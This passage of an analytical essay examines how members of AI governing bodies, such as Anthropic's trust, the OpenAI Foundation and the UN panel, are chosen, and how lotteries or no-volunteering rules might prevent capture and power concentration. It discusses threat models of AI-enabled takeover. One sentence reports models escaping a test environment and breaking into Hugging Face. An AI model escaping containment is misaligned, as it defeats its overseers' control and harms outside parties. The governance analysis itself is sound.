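# Choosing the members of AI governing bodies so that power does not concentrate

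## What these designs are and what they are meant to prevent

An AI governing body is a group of people with authority over how a company or country builds and uses artificial intelligence. Company boards of directors are the most familiar kind. Others include trusts that appoint a company's directors, government regulators, international panels of experts, and councils that oversee a national AI project. Their powers vary a lot, but somebody has to choose each body's members, and the people and companies with the most at stake have good reason to want a say in the choice.

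Members of governing bodies are usually elected, appointed, or chosen by the existing members. These methods tend to favour people who want the job and outside interests that want a sympathetic member. Some less common designs try to remove that advantage. Sortition, or selection by lot, means choosing members by random draw. A no-volunteering rule bars from an office anyone who asks or campaigns for it. Verifiable randomness means random numbers that anyone can check were not chosen or predicted by anybody, so that the official who runs a draw cannot rig it unnoticed.

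These designs are meant to prevent capture and power concentration. Capture means that a body comes to serve an outside interest, or one faction, instead of its stated purpose. Power concentration means that a few people gain control over decisions that others can no longer check or reverse. Capture can go on for decades without leading to power concentration, as when a regulator goes easy on one industry. The worry about AI is that capture may quickly lead to power concentration.

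### What an AI governing body may control

The most obvious power is deciding whether a company may sell or publish a new model. OpenAI's board, for instance, can reverse management's safety decisions, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But only three of the twelve companies in that comparison were overseen by a board-level risk committee.

A body might also have the power to halt training (the long computation that produces a model) or to stop AI agents that are already running. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. It treats a stop authority that nobody has ever used or tested as a claim rather than a fact.

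A governing body might also control access to AI models. Companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Someone therefore decides who gets the most capable systems. A body with that power could give a legislature and its auditors the same tools as the executive they are supposed to check, or it could keep the best tools for its friends.

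The least familiar power is control over the written values on which a company trains its model. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, publishes these values in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says that its content directly shapes how Claude behaves. One passage, quoted in the essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. That may be a useful safeguard against a rogue employee, but it is weaker against whoever controls the document because, as a critic points out in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it.

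### Why control of such a body could matter more than control of an ordinary regulator

If airlines win over the official who sets landing fees, passengers pay too much for a while. Newspapers, courts, rival firms and the next government can all push back. The argument that AI is different is mostly that this pushback could stop working.

Power could concentrate through the automation of AI research. If AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems, years of progress might fit into months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only as long as none of them becomes far better than the rest at thinking and acting. The group, which includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, calls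 the evidence that such an explosion could happen preliminary and in places mixed.

Hadshar's argument in the 80,000 Hours profile relies more on labour. Large projects have always needed many people, and those people can refuse. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with a large AI workforce would need to persuade hardly anyone, and workers can't strike effectively if nobody needs their labour. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar also said that checks and balances that evolved over centuries at human speeds may not work at AI speeds.

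Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation where Hadshar works, connects all this to boards in particular. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Whoever first builds artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, must decide what values to give it.
2. The obvious arrangement leaves the final say with the project's governing board, including when the written values are unclear or someone wants to change them.
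3. The board then controls how the systems behave, and how the later systems that the project builds behave.
4. After a large enough intelligence explosion, those systems could overpower everyone else's, and the board would in effect be a world government.

The argument depends mostly on the jump to world government, which in turn depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how far one project can keep it to itself. Forethought labels the note as work in progress. It considers a private company the least likely candidate, since the company's own state could monitor it and step in.

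Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts who rated power centralization gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no further AI-specific precautions (95% interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Among all the experts, 23.5% put it in their top three concerns. The category also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss above $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so the 18% is not an estimate of the chance that a small group takes over.

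There are decent reasons to think power will stay spread out. AI capabilities may level off or spread quickly to competitors, and the people who hold power today will fight to keep it. Hadshar also concedes that some concentration could lower other risks, because a developer without rivals has less reason to skimp on safety. These points weaken the case for the extreme scenarios more than the case for caring who sits on the board. Even without an intelligence explosion, people would have reason to try to capture a body that can halt one company's training while letting its competitor's continue.

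Giving AI governing bodies strong powers also creates a risk, because anyone seeking power has a reason to try to control a body that can stop a laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of laboratories might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to abuse theirs.

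Choosing a governing body's members well can only partly prevent power from concentrating, as an invented scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile illustrates. An AI company called Apex obtains three of the nine seats on a national Oversight Council, too few to decide anything alone. But Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. Over the years, AI systems from Apex and its merger partner come to draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what the other members see. Better selection would have addressed the three seats but would not have removed the AI advisers.

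### The example board and the five stages of selection

The worked examples use a board of 15 people, called the example board, that can halt the training of an AI model if 8 of them vote to do so. A faction that wants to use a halt against a rival company needs 8 members. When every seat is full, a faction that wants to prevent a halt also needs 8, since 7 opponents still leave 8 votes in favour. But if three seats are vacant, 5 opponents are enough, because they leave only 7 of the 12 remaining members to vote for a halt. Someone who only wants training to continue can therefore achieve this partly by keeping seats empty, which is probably easier to do unnoticed than filling them with allies.

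Selection to any such board has five stages, and ambition or capture can get in at each.

1. Eligibility: who may serve at all. Suppose the rules demand ten years' experience of training large models. Nearly everyone who qualifies will have worked for the few companies that the board is supposed to restrain, and many may still own shares in them.
2. Entry to the pool, which is the list of people from whom someone makes the choice. Suppose 1% of eligible people have ties to one company, which urges them all to apply while hardly anyone else bothers, so that they make up 40% of the pool. An honest draw of 15 then seats six of them on average.
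3. Picking: who gets a seat. A minister with the power of appointment names eight people who owe him their careers. Under a lottery, the same minister might hold the draw in private, dislike the result and hold it again.
4. Acceptance: who says yes. Serving means a year away from work on modest pay. A nurse and a shop owner turn their places down. A consultant whose firm has AI clients, and will keep paying her salary, takes hers.
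5. Term: how long members serve, and whether they can return. A member who leaves in March is hoping for a job at the company whose training run comes up for a vote in February.

In the pool example, the draw was fair, but the board was still badly skewed because of self-selection, meaning that people chose whether to enter the pool.

### Which stage each method acts on

Election, appointment and lottery are ways to pick a governing body's members. They leave much of the rest of its design open, although people often talk about them as complete alternatives.

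| Method | How it works | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Election | Voters choose among candidates | Picking; candidates usually put themselves in the pool |
| Appointment | An office-holder or another body names the members | Picking, and often the pool too, since the appointer draws up the list |
| Self-perpetuating board | Sitting members choose their successors | Picking; a majority can also outlast its own members' terms |
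| Sortition | A random draw decides | Picking only |
| Qualified lottery | People first pass a test of competence or receive a nomination, and then a random draw decides | Eligibility (a test) or the pool (a nomination), then picking |
| No-volunteering rule | The rules bar anyone who asks or campaigns for the office | Entry to the pool |

None of these designs deals with people who refuse to serve, and none sets the length of a term. A no-volunteering rule can't fill a board by itself because it only removes names from a pool. It also needs a source of names, such as a population register or nominations by other people, and a way to choose among them.

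Sortition, or choosing members by lottery, differs from the no-volunteering rule, though the two are easy to confuse because both seem to keep out people who chase office. A lottery among volunteers, which is how ancient Athens filled many of its offices, chooses only from people who put themselves forward. Whether a lottery keeps ambitious people out therefore depends a great deal on how the organisers fill the pool.

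### Three aims that people often confuse

A power-seeker is someone who wants an office mainly for the control it gives. Keeping power-seekers out, preventing capture, and representing the public are three different aims. Advocates of random selection can conflate them, but a design can achieve one without achieving the others.

If the example board consisted of 15 modest people with no ambitions, they might still be easy to capture if everything they knew about the model came from the company that built it. If the members were instead ambitious politicians from hostile parties, all of them would be seeking power, but an outside company might struggle to win over the eight members it needs for a majority because they would watch each other for any sign of a deal.

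Representation is a separate aim from the other two. Organisers can use a stratified draw, which is random but constrained so that the panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and region. If they draw from volunteers, the panel may match the country on those traits and still consist entirely of people who wanted to be there. A plain lottery doesn't guarantee representation on a small body either. A group that makes up 5% of the population has about a 46% chance of having no members on a randomly drawn board of 15 (0.95^15). A rule against volunteering helps keep out ambitious people, but it may make the body less representative by excluding some who applied because they had already lost a job to AI.

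Even a board that met all three aims could fail at its job. Rosenbacke and colleagues say people need information, authority, independence and time before they can decide to stop a system. The choice of members mostly affects independence. The other three depend on the board's legal powers, its staff and how early it hears about a training run.

### How much anyone knows

There is little direct evidence about AI bodies. Hadshar writes of efforts against AI-enabled power concentration in general that "We don't know yet what works, because so few people have tried anything". She knew of only a few dozen people working on the problem. Selection rules for governing bodies are a small part of that field.

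Anyone who wants to judge these designs has to piece the case together from evidence of quite different kinds:

- case reports on how AI companies and governments choose members now
- written proposals to fill AI bodies by lot
- theoretical arguments about lotteries and about rules against seeking office
- the history of Athens, Venice and Florence
- experiments on randomly chosen leaders and on people who seek power
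- mathematical and technical analysis of how to draw a panel and how to prove the draw honest
- the record of randomly selected panels that have met to discuss AI

Most of this evidence comes from outside AI. Venetian nominating committees and laboratory experiments with students can show how a selection rule changes who ends up in charge, but neither the committees nor the students had to oversee a company that also supplied their advisers.

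## How AI governing bodies choose their members now

Anthropic, OpenAI and the United Nations have each set up a body that is supposed to look beyond the interests of one company or country. People who already hold some office choose the members of all three bodies, and none uses a lottery. The bodies differ mainly in which office-holders choose the members and who can undo the choice.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

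Stockholders elect the directors of an ordinary company and can remove them. In 2023 Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, so that most of its directors would answer to the trust as well as to stockholders. The trust owns a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that number would grow in steps to a majority of the board within four years.

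Anthropic's board chose the first trustees itself, after a year of searching and interviewing. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust's outside lawyers compare this with the way a hospital's directors appoint their successors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The pool is therefore probably a short list of people the trustees or the company already had in mind, and the company has a say in who oversees it.

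The trust's expertise has also shifted. One of the first five trustees was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. The 2026 appointments were Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic announced in July. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Although this shift isn't capture, trustees who can't judge a technical claim themselves will have to rely on someone else, most obviously Anthropic.

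Anthropic's board has seven seats. The pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each member as of early October 2026. Common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had not yet filled its fourth seat, which Jay Kreps gave up in May.

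Three of the five trustees may be enough to control this board. If the trustees decide by simple majority, which outsiders couldn't confirm in October because the trust agreement wasn't public, three who agree can replace the other two when their one-year terms end. They can also pick four of the seven directors, a majority of the board. The short terms make trustees answerable only to one another, because the trustees themselves decide who is reappointed.

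The trust's directors can win a vote by four to three when every seat is filled, but the empty seat makes the count three to three. In a tie, loops found, the chief executive decides unless he has a conflict of interest. The trust therefore loses its majority just by being slow to appoint someone, though there is no sign that anyone left this seat empty on purpose. The example board has the same weakness.

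#### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the listing gave its founders a separate source of control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company called Founder LLC. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't elect. A majority of the seven decides how to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If the continuing founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the public shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI.

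On the same assumption about how trustees vote, four founders and three trustees could fill every seat on the board.

Anthropic's trust is strong protection against capture by investors, but it does much less against capture from inside. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but thezvi notes that they receive shares without ordinary voting rights. Anthropic created the trust to make the board more independent. But because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

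The founders' share disappears once most of the co-founders have gone. The board then splits into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. If the board still has seven seats by then, no group will have more than three, so a newcomer relying on the regular elections would need to win at least two rounds to get a majority.

Critics have worried for years about whether anyone can overrule the trust. From the start, sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained that the trust is an experiment and that few people get such a thing right the first time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the flotation, warned that undisclosed terms could leave the trustees with no real power. loops did not find the supermajority provision in the company's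 certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After the October filing, thezvi read the new rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust is well protected against outside shareholders but keeps its power only as long as the people it oversees allow it.

The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they would have to act through the directors they elect. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss their chief executive and used it in 2023.

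### The OpenAI Foundation and the dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Several venture capitalists and Microsoft, the main investor, pressed for his return. He was back after five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

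The directors were independent enough to act against their own chief executive, so it's hard to call this a failure of selection. But they couldn't run the company without its staff, who held valuable equity and had somewhere else to go. Hadshar counts workers' ability to refuse as a check on power, but here it worked against a board that was itself meant to check power.

The crisis also changed who governed OpenAI. Investors and staff could make it nearly impossible for directors to stay, so they didn't need a formal right to remove them. Their pressure first affected the last of the five stages, the term of office, and then shaped the choice of replacements. TIME wrote that the new board seemed better suited to a high-growth company than to a laboratory worried about dangerous AI.

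Some people say that boards like OpenAI's have too much freedom. Fortune compares OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which had a board that its owner, Unilever, couldn't easily remove. Seven US states withdrew almost $1 billion in pension investments from Unilever. One critic, Fried, told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever. That is a reasonable objection to a board that nobody can dismiss, but OpenAI's directors turned out to be much easier to remove than the formal rules suggested.

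#### The board after the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which OpenAI's *Our structure* describes as still controlling the business, now called OpenAI Group. The Foundation's directors choose the members of their own board. They alone can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but Not For Private Gain's *November Update* points out that their right to remove those directors is not exclusive, so someone else may also be able to do so.

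The Foundation has a lot of power over the company on paper, but the two boards have almost the same members. *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, identified Zico Kolter, a part-time director, as the only person who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the company's directors, nearly all of its own board members would be voting on their own removal.

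The attorneys general required OpenAI to add a second Foundation-only director within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. In September OpenAI still hadn't named one. It had instead added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom the OpenAI Foundation introduced as the heads of the bank Nubank and the financial company BNY. Both companies are OpenAI customers, and OpenAI profiles them on its website. This doesn't prove that either man is biased, but the company's board decides for itself which outside interests compromise a director's independence.

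The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, the researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees. The title of the announcement mentions only the Foundation's board, whereas the earlier one named both boards, so he may be the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. His appointment also suggests that the pool of qualified candidates is small, since two rival companies, each looking for someone independent who understands the risks of AI, chose him.

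Kolter chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the company from releasing a model. He testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that questions it asked before final reviews had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is encouraging, and in one way it is better evidence than the events of 2023, because a committee probably needs to delay a release more often than dismiss a chief executive. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or how much they cost the company.

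In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes, and found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats membership as one of five design choices, along with the board's responsibilities, legal structure, decision-making and resources. By that standard, even if OpenAI replaced every member of the committee with someone more independent, the committee could still learn of such incidents too late.

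### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and recommends 40 names, and the General Assembly appoints them. It appointed the first members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States.

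Unlike the two companies, the UN invites people to apply. This lets outsiders put themselves forward, but the pool then consists partly of people who wanted the job and people whose employers encouraged them to apply. The Secretary-General has most of the power over the choice, because the Assembly votes on candidates his office has already picked.

The resolution allows no more than two panel members to share a nationality or an affiliation, so a single company can employ at most 5% of the panel. Members must also disclose conflicts of interest. The cap is crude, since a company could still have former employees on the panel, or academics who depend on it for computing power. But the cap is easier for an outsider to check than any safeguard at Anthropic or OpenAI.

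The panel summarises research and cannot stop a company from doing anything, so there is less to gain from capturing it than from capturing a board that can halt training.

### Evaluators and auditors who need a company's permission

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory and test its models. He made the pledge in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which also called for companies to coordinate on the speed of development. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had promised OpenAI would also use embedded evaluators. After Anthropic's October filing, thezvi concluded that the company would go ahead with the evaluators but would do the rest of what Amodei proposed only if the whole industry joined in.

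Evaluators influence what a laboratory's directors know, though they don't govern it. The laboratory decides which evaluators to let in, so it controls both who is considered and who is chosen. An evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften a finding, even if nobody asks for that. Embedding evaluators may still be an improvement, because someone inside the building can notice things the laboratory would never think to report. The arrangement would be more convincing if someone other than the laboratory chose the evaluators and had the sole power to end it.

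The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a similar gap. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and it has no legal force. If companies pick these auditors the way they normally pick financial auditors, each auditor will depend on the company it audits for its next contract. A committee drawn from existing directors also leaves the board's membership unchanged. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed in October, though the trust had elected both, not management.

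### The cases compared

| Body | Eligibility | Entry to the pool | Picking | Acceptance | Term and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | No financial stake in Anthropic | Probably names known to trustees or the company | Sitting trustees, in consultation with Anthropic | Trustees must do without a stake | One year; the other trustees decide on renewal |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least two directors must stay off the company's board | Probably names known to the directors | Sitting directors | Some members run other companies | Staff and investors forced changes in 2023 |
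| UN panel | No more than two members per nationality or affiliation | Open call | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Members serve in a personal capacity | Three years |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders | Whomever the laboratory considers | The laboratory | Evaluators must accept the laboratory's terms | Probably up to the laboratory |

The two companies' bodies seem most vulnerable when candidates enter the pool, because a name can be removed before anyone outside knows it was there. An open call would fix that, though a company with a stake in the outcome could then fill the pool with candidates it favors. A lottery alone would not fix it, because it changes only how members are picked from the pool.

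Cases like these show how a rule works when people resist it. OpenAI's rules let its board dismiss the chief executive, but when the board did so in November 2023, the dismissal lasted only about five days. This one crisis can't show how a board chosen differently would have acted. Randomly chosen directors might have given in sooner because they knew less about the company, or held out longer because they had no careers in the industry to protect.

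The cases that become public are also unrepresentative, because newspapers report dramatic defeats but usually miss it when a director quietly gets a release postponed. Kolter's two delays became public only because Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman went to trial and Kolter had to testify.

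## Proposals to choose members of AI bodies by lot

None of the bodies in the previous section chooses its members at random, but since 2023 several writers have proposed that some AI body should. Most of the proposals are short essays, and they tend to be clearer about what members would discuss than about how they would be selected, paid or persuaded to attend. Under one proposal, a company that ignored the result would lose federal contracts, but under most, it would suffer only some damage to its reputation.

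### A global citizens' assembly on AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for his scepticism about AI, both told the US Congress that the country needed an AI regulator comparable to the agency that approves medicines. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) pointed out in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that neither man had mentioned the public. They proposed a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations or decisions. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who had served on the committee governing one such assembly in France, Andrew Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures, and Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister.

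In their plan, the UN would commission a global assembly to agree on limits for AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development. Local assemblies would meet alongside it and write policies for their own political and legal circumstances. Everyone else could contribute through online platforms, and AI tools would help assembly members understand the subject. Landemore and her co-authors don't give a size or a term. They mention as one precedent the European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a website that drew 5 million visitors.

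The practical difficulty is deciding who runs the assembly. Landemore and colleagues would leave its design and organisation to separate groups of stakeholders, including leaders in AI. A company could then influence the assembly by helping to choose the experts who brief it, even without allies among the members. The proposed safeguard is to split the work between several groups and to add former members of citizens' assemblies, balanced between the Global North and South. That would make it hard for one company to take over the process, but it might not help much against an interest that all AI companies share, such as avoiding legal liability.

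Organisers could avoid part of this problem by using an assembly that already exists. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Landemore backed plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a UN summit in September 2024. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) proposes something similar for an assembly that was then being set up, with climate change as its first subject. The organisers of such a body would have settled many of its rules before AI companies had much reason to influence them.

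Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) included two options that avoid the cost of a new assembly. In one, an expert group would have money to commission deliberation on AI from assemblies that already meet, for example by paying a standing climate assembly to consider AI's environmental effects. In the other, a network of partners would hold local dialogues on a common plan and combine the findings in a global report. But the expert group would choose the questions put to citizens, and whoever wrote the global report would decide which answers were important.

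#### The people who are never drawn

A global assembly of 10,000 people would include about one in every 800,000 people. Everyone else would have to accept conclusions that strangers reached on their behalf.

Tang answers this objection in a transcript from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang argues that randomly selected groups of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to agree on the same things, so a random draw mostly saves time. But Tang says the people left out also need places to meet, at every level, where they can gather knowledge and pass it to the assembly. Tang would also add more direct democracy.

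The statistical argument holds for the opinions members arrive with, since a random sample of 1,000 closely matches the population. It's less clear that two assemblies would still agree after months of hearing different experts. Organisers could test this by running two assemblies separately on the same question, though that would double the cost.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes how much research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, which usually produce groups that meet for a limited time. It favors studying enduring publics and how they shape what people do together. I think this is the right worry about a one-off assembly, because after the members go home there may be nobody left to notice if a laboratory ignores them.

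#### A faster version that starts with chatbots

By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time for the original plan. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes starting with something much quicker and replacing it in stages:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. AI models turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, with regional differences left visible.
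2. People discuss the draft with one another online, in real time, with AI facilitators. They can correct the models' reasoning and replace their recommendations.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, combined with referendums where possible. The results go to a final global citizens' assembly, which the UN convenes and which can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The chatbot stage is not sortition, because the people who answer have chosen to use ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar product. The companies with the most at stake would also be asking the questions. Landemore accepts that the resulting draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women entirely, and later generations corrected them rather than discarding them. But those corrections took a very long time, whereas a company could train a model on an interim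 draft almost at once.

Landemore also worries about the models that would summarise the answers. The Economist compared the apparent values of 25 AI models with survey responses from 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any of those countries. A draft written by such models could reflect one narrow culture. She suggests having several models debate one another, which would at least leave a record of the positions they considered and dropped. A few companies would still control all the models, so she relies on people in the later stages to catch what the models miss.

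The finished constitution would have about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and anyone who violated it would damage their own reputation. Landemore admits that many of the declaration's signatories violate it daily. She expects a stronger incentive to come from shutting those who refuse to take part out of joint safety research and favourable deals on chips and computing power. These penalties would work only if the countries that control the chips agreed to impose them, and those countries are among the ones the constitution most needs to restrain.

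### An assembly as a witness that rivals can trust

A later essay gives a citizens' assembly a narrower job. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that one could help rival laboratories and governments slow down together. The argument borrows from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose:

1. There are two races. Laboratories race one another, and so do the governments in Washington and Beijing.
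2. The race between governments protects the race between laboratories. "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules.
3. People usually treat both races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. Only an outside power that can force everyone to stop would then solve the problem.
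4. Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt, a story that comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if every one of them keeps to his post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. Nobody prefers the hare, so a hunter leaves only if he stops trusting the others.
5. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that one laboratory or country could get by racing on.
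6. Players in a stag hunt don't need coercion. They need assurance that the others are keeping to their posts, which takes verification and a witness whom all of them believe.
7. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could provide verification. But the laboratories engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival company has little reason to trust the findings, and a rival government has even less.

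Landemore and Tang propose as the witness a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

An invented example shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a laboratory, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. A laboratory with one rival should slow down if it is more than 60% confident that the rival will too. With five rivals who decide independently, it needs to be just over 90% confident in each of them, because 0.9^5 is only 0.59. A witness who raised that confidence could lead laboratories to slow down instead of racing, without changing what any of them wants.

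The argument depends on whether the races are stag hunts. Suppose that racing alone is worth 20 if things go well and 0 if they end in ruin, while a shared slowdown is still worth 10. A laboratory that puts the chance of ruin above 50% prefers the slowdown. One that puts it at 10% values racing alone at 18, so it would race even if the witness's report made it certain that everyone else had stopped.

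Landemore and Tang believe that everyone would gain more from slowing down together than from taking a temporary lead and risking a disaster that would also hit the leader. They may well be right about what is good for the laboratories and governments. But each player acts on its own estimate of the danger, and a single confident player can make the slowdown fail. Better evidence about how dangerous the models are might therefore help a slowdown as much as a trusted witness would.

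I'm also unsure that an assembly could be this witness. Its members would be hard to dismiss as agents of a rival, an advantage over evaluators whom a laboratory picked. But they couldn't inspect a training run themselves, so they would be passing on what an evaluator told them. An assembly would add more if it chose the evaluators and set the risk thresholds. Both governments would also have to believe the draw was honest, and members from a country that punishes dissent might not feel free to report that their own government was cheating.

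### Citizens who choose an AI's constitution

Kevin Frazier's proposal is the most detailed of those that use a lottery. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, starts from the written values on which companies train their models, such as Claude's constitution. A small number of private actors write these documents, and he wants the American public to have some control over them. His People's AI Constitution Council would work as follows:

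- Members: 100 randomly selected people who are representative of the whole United States.
- Training: a three-month briefing before the term starts, first on the basics of AI and then on how companies train models on constitutions. Experts in government and industry prepare the material. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would probably help compile and vet it.
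- Term: two years.
- Task: selecting three constitutions. The Council doesn't write them.
- Candidates: AI laboratories, a few nonprofit and university research groups, and any member of the public whose text gathers at least 100,000 electronic signatures can submit one.
- Enforcement: some federal contracts require a model trained on one of the three constitutions.
- Revision: CAISI studies how the models behave and can call the Council back with sample amendments if the technology outgrows a constitution. The next Council can keep, amend or replace all three.

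No law would force a company to use any of these constitutions. It could turn down the federal contracts, or sell other customers a model trained differently. Frazier replies that few laboratories would give up such lucrative contracts, and that large firms and nonprofits would probably come to prefer models that meet the same standard. That seems plausible for a company that sells mainly to institutions, but one that earns most of its money from individual subscribers would lose less by ignoring the standard.

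Offering three constitutions weakens the Council. If two of them require the model to refuse to help anyone seize power and the third is vague about it, a company that dislikes the rule can pick the third. On any single question, the Council's real standard is the loosest of the three. It could fix this by requiring all three to include a few of the same clauses.

The voting rule would also affect how many members a faction needs. If each member casts three votes and the three most popular texts win, 51 members who vote together can choose all three constitutions. Under a proportional method such as the single transferable vote, in which members rank the candidates and surplus votes pass to later choices, any 26 members who agree on a text can guarantee that it wins. This protects minorities on the Council, but it also makes it easier for a faction of 26 to add a loose constitution that a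 company wants.

A lottery makes it hard to pack the Council itself, so anyone with an interest in the outcome would do better to influence the material that reaches it. Laboratories can submit a constitution without collecting signatures, while a group of worried parents would need 100,000. Industry experts would help to write the briefing. CAISI wouldn't choose the constitutions, and Frazier describes its analysis as objective, but it is part of the executive branch. A president who wanted models to be more obedient to the government could appoint a new head of CAISI, who might then call the members back and offer them amendments to that effect.

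### Lotteries for ethics boards and wider government

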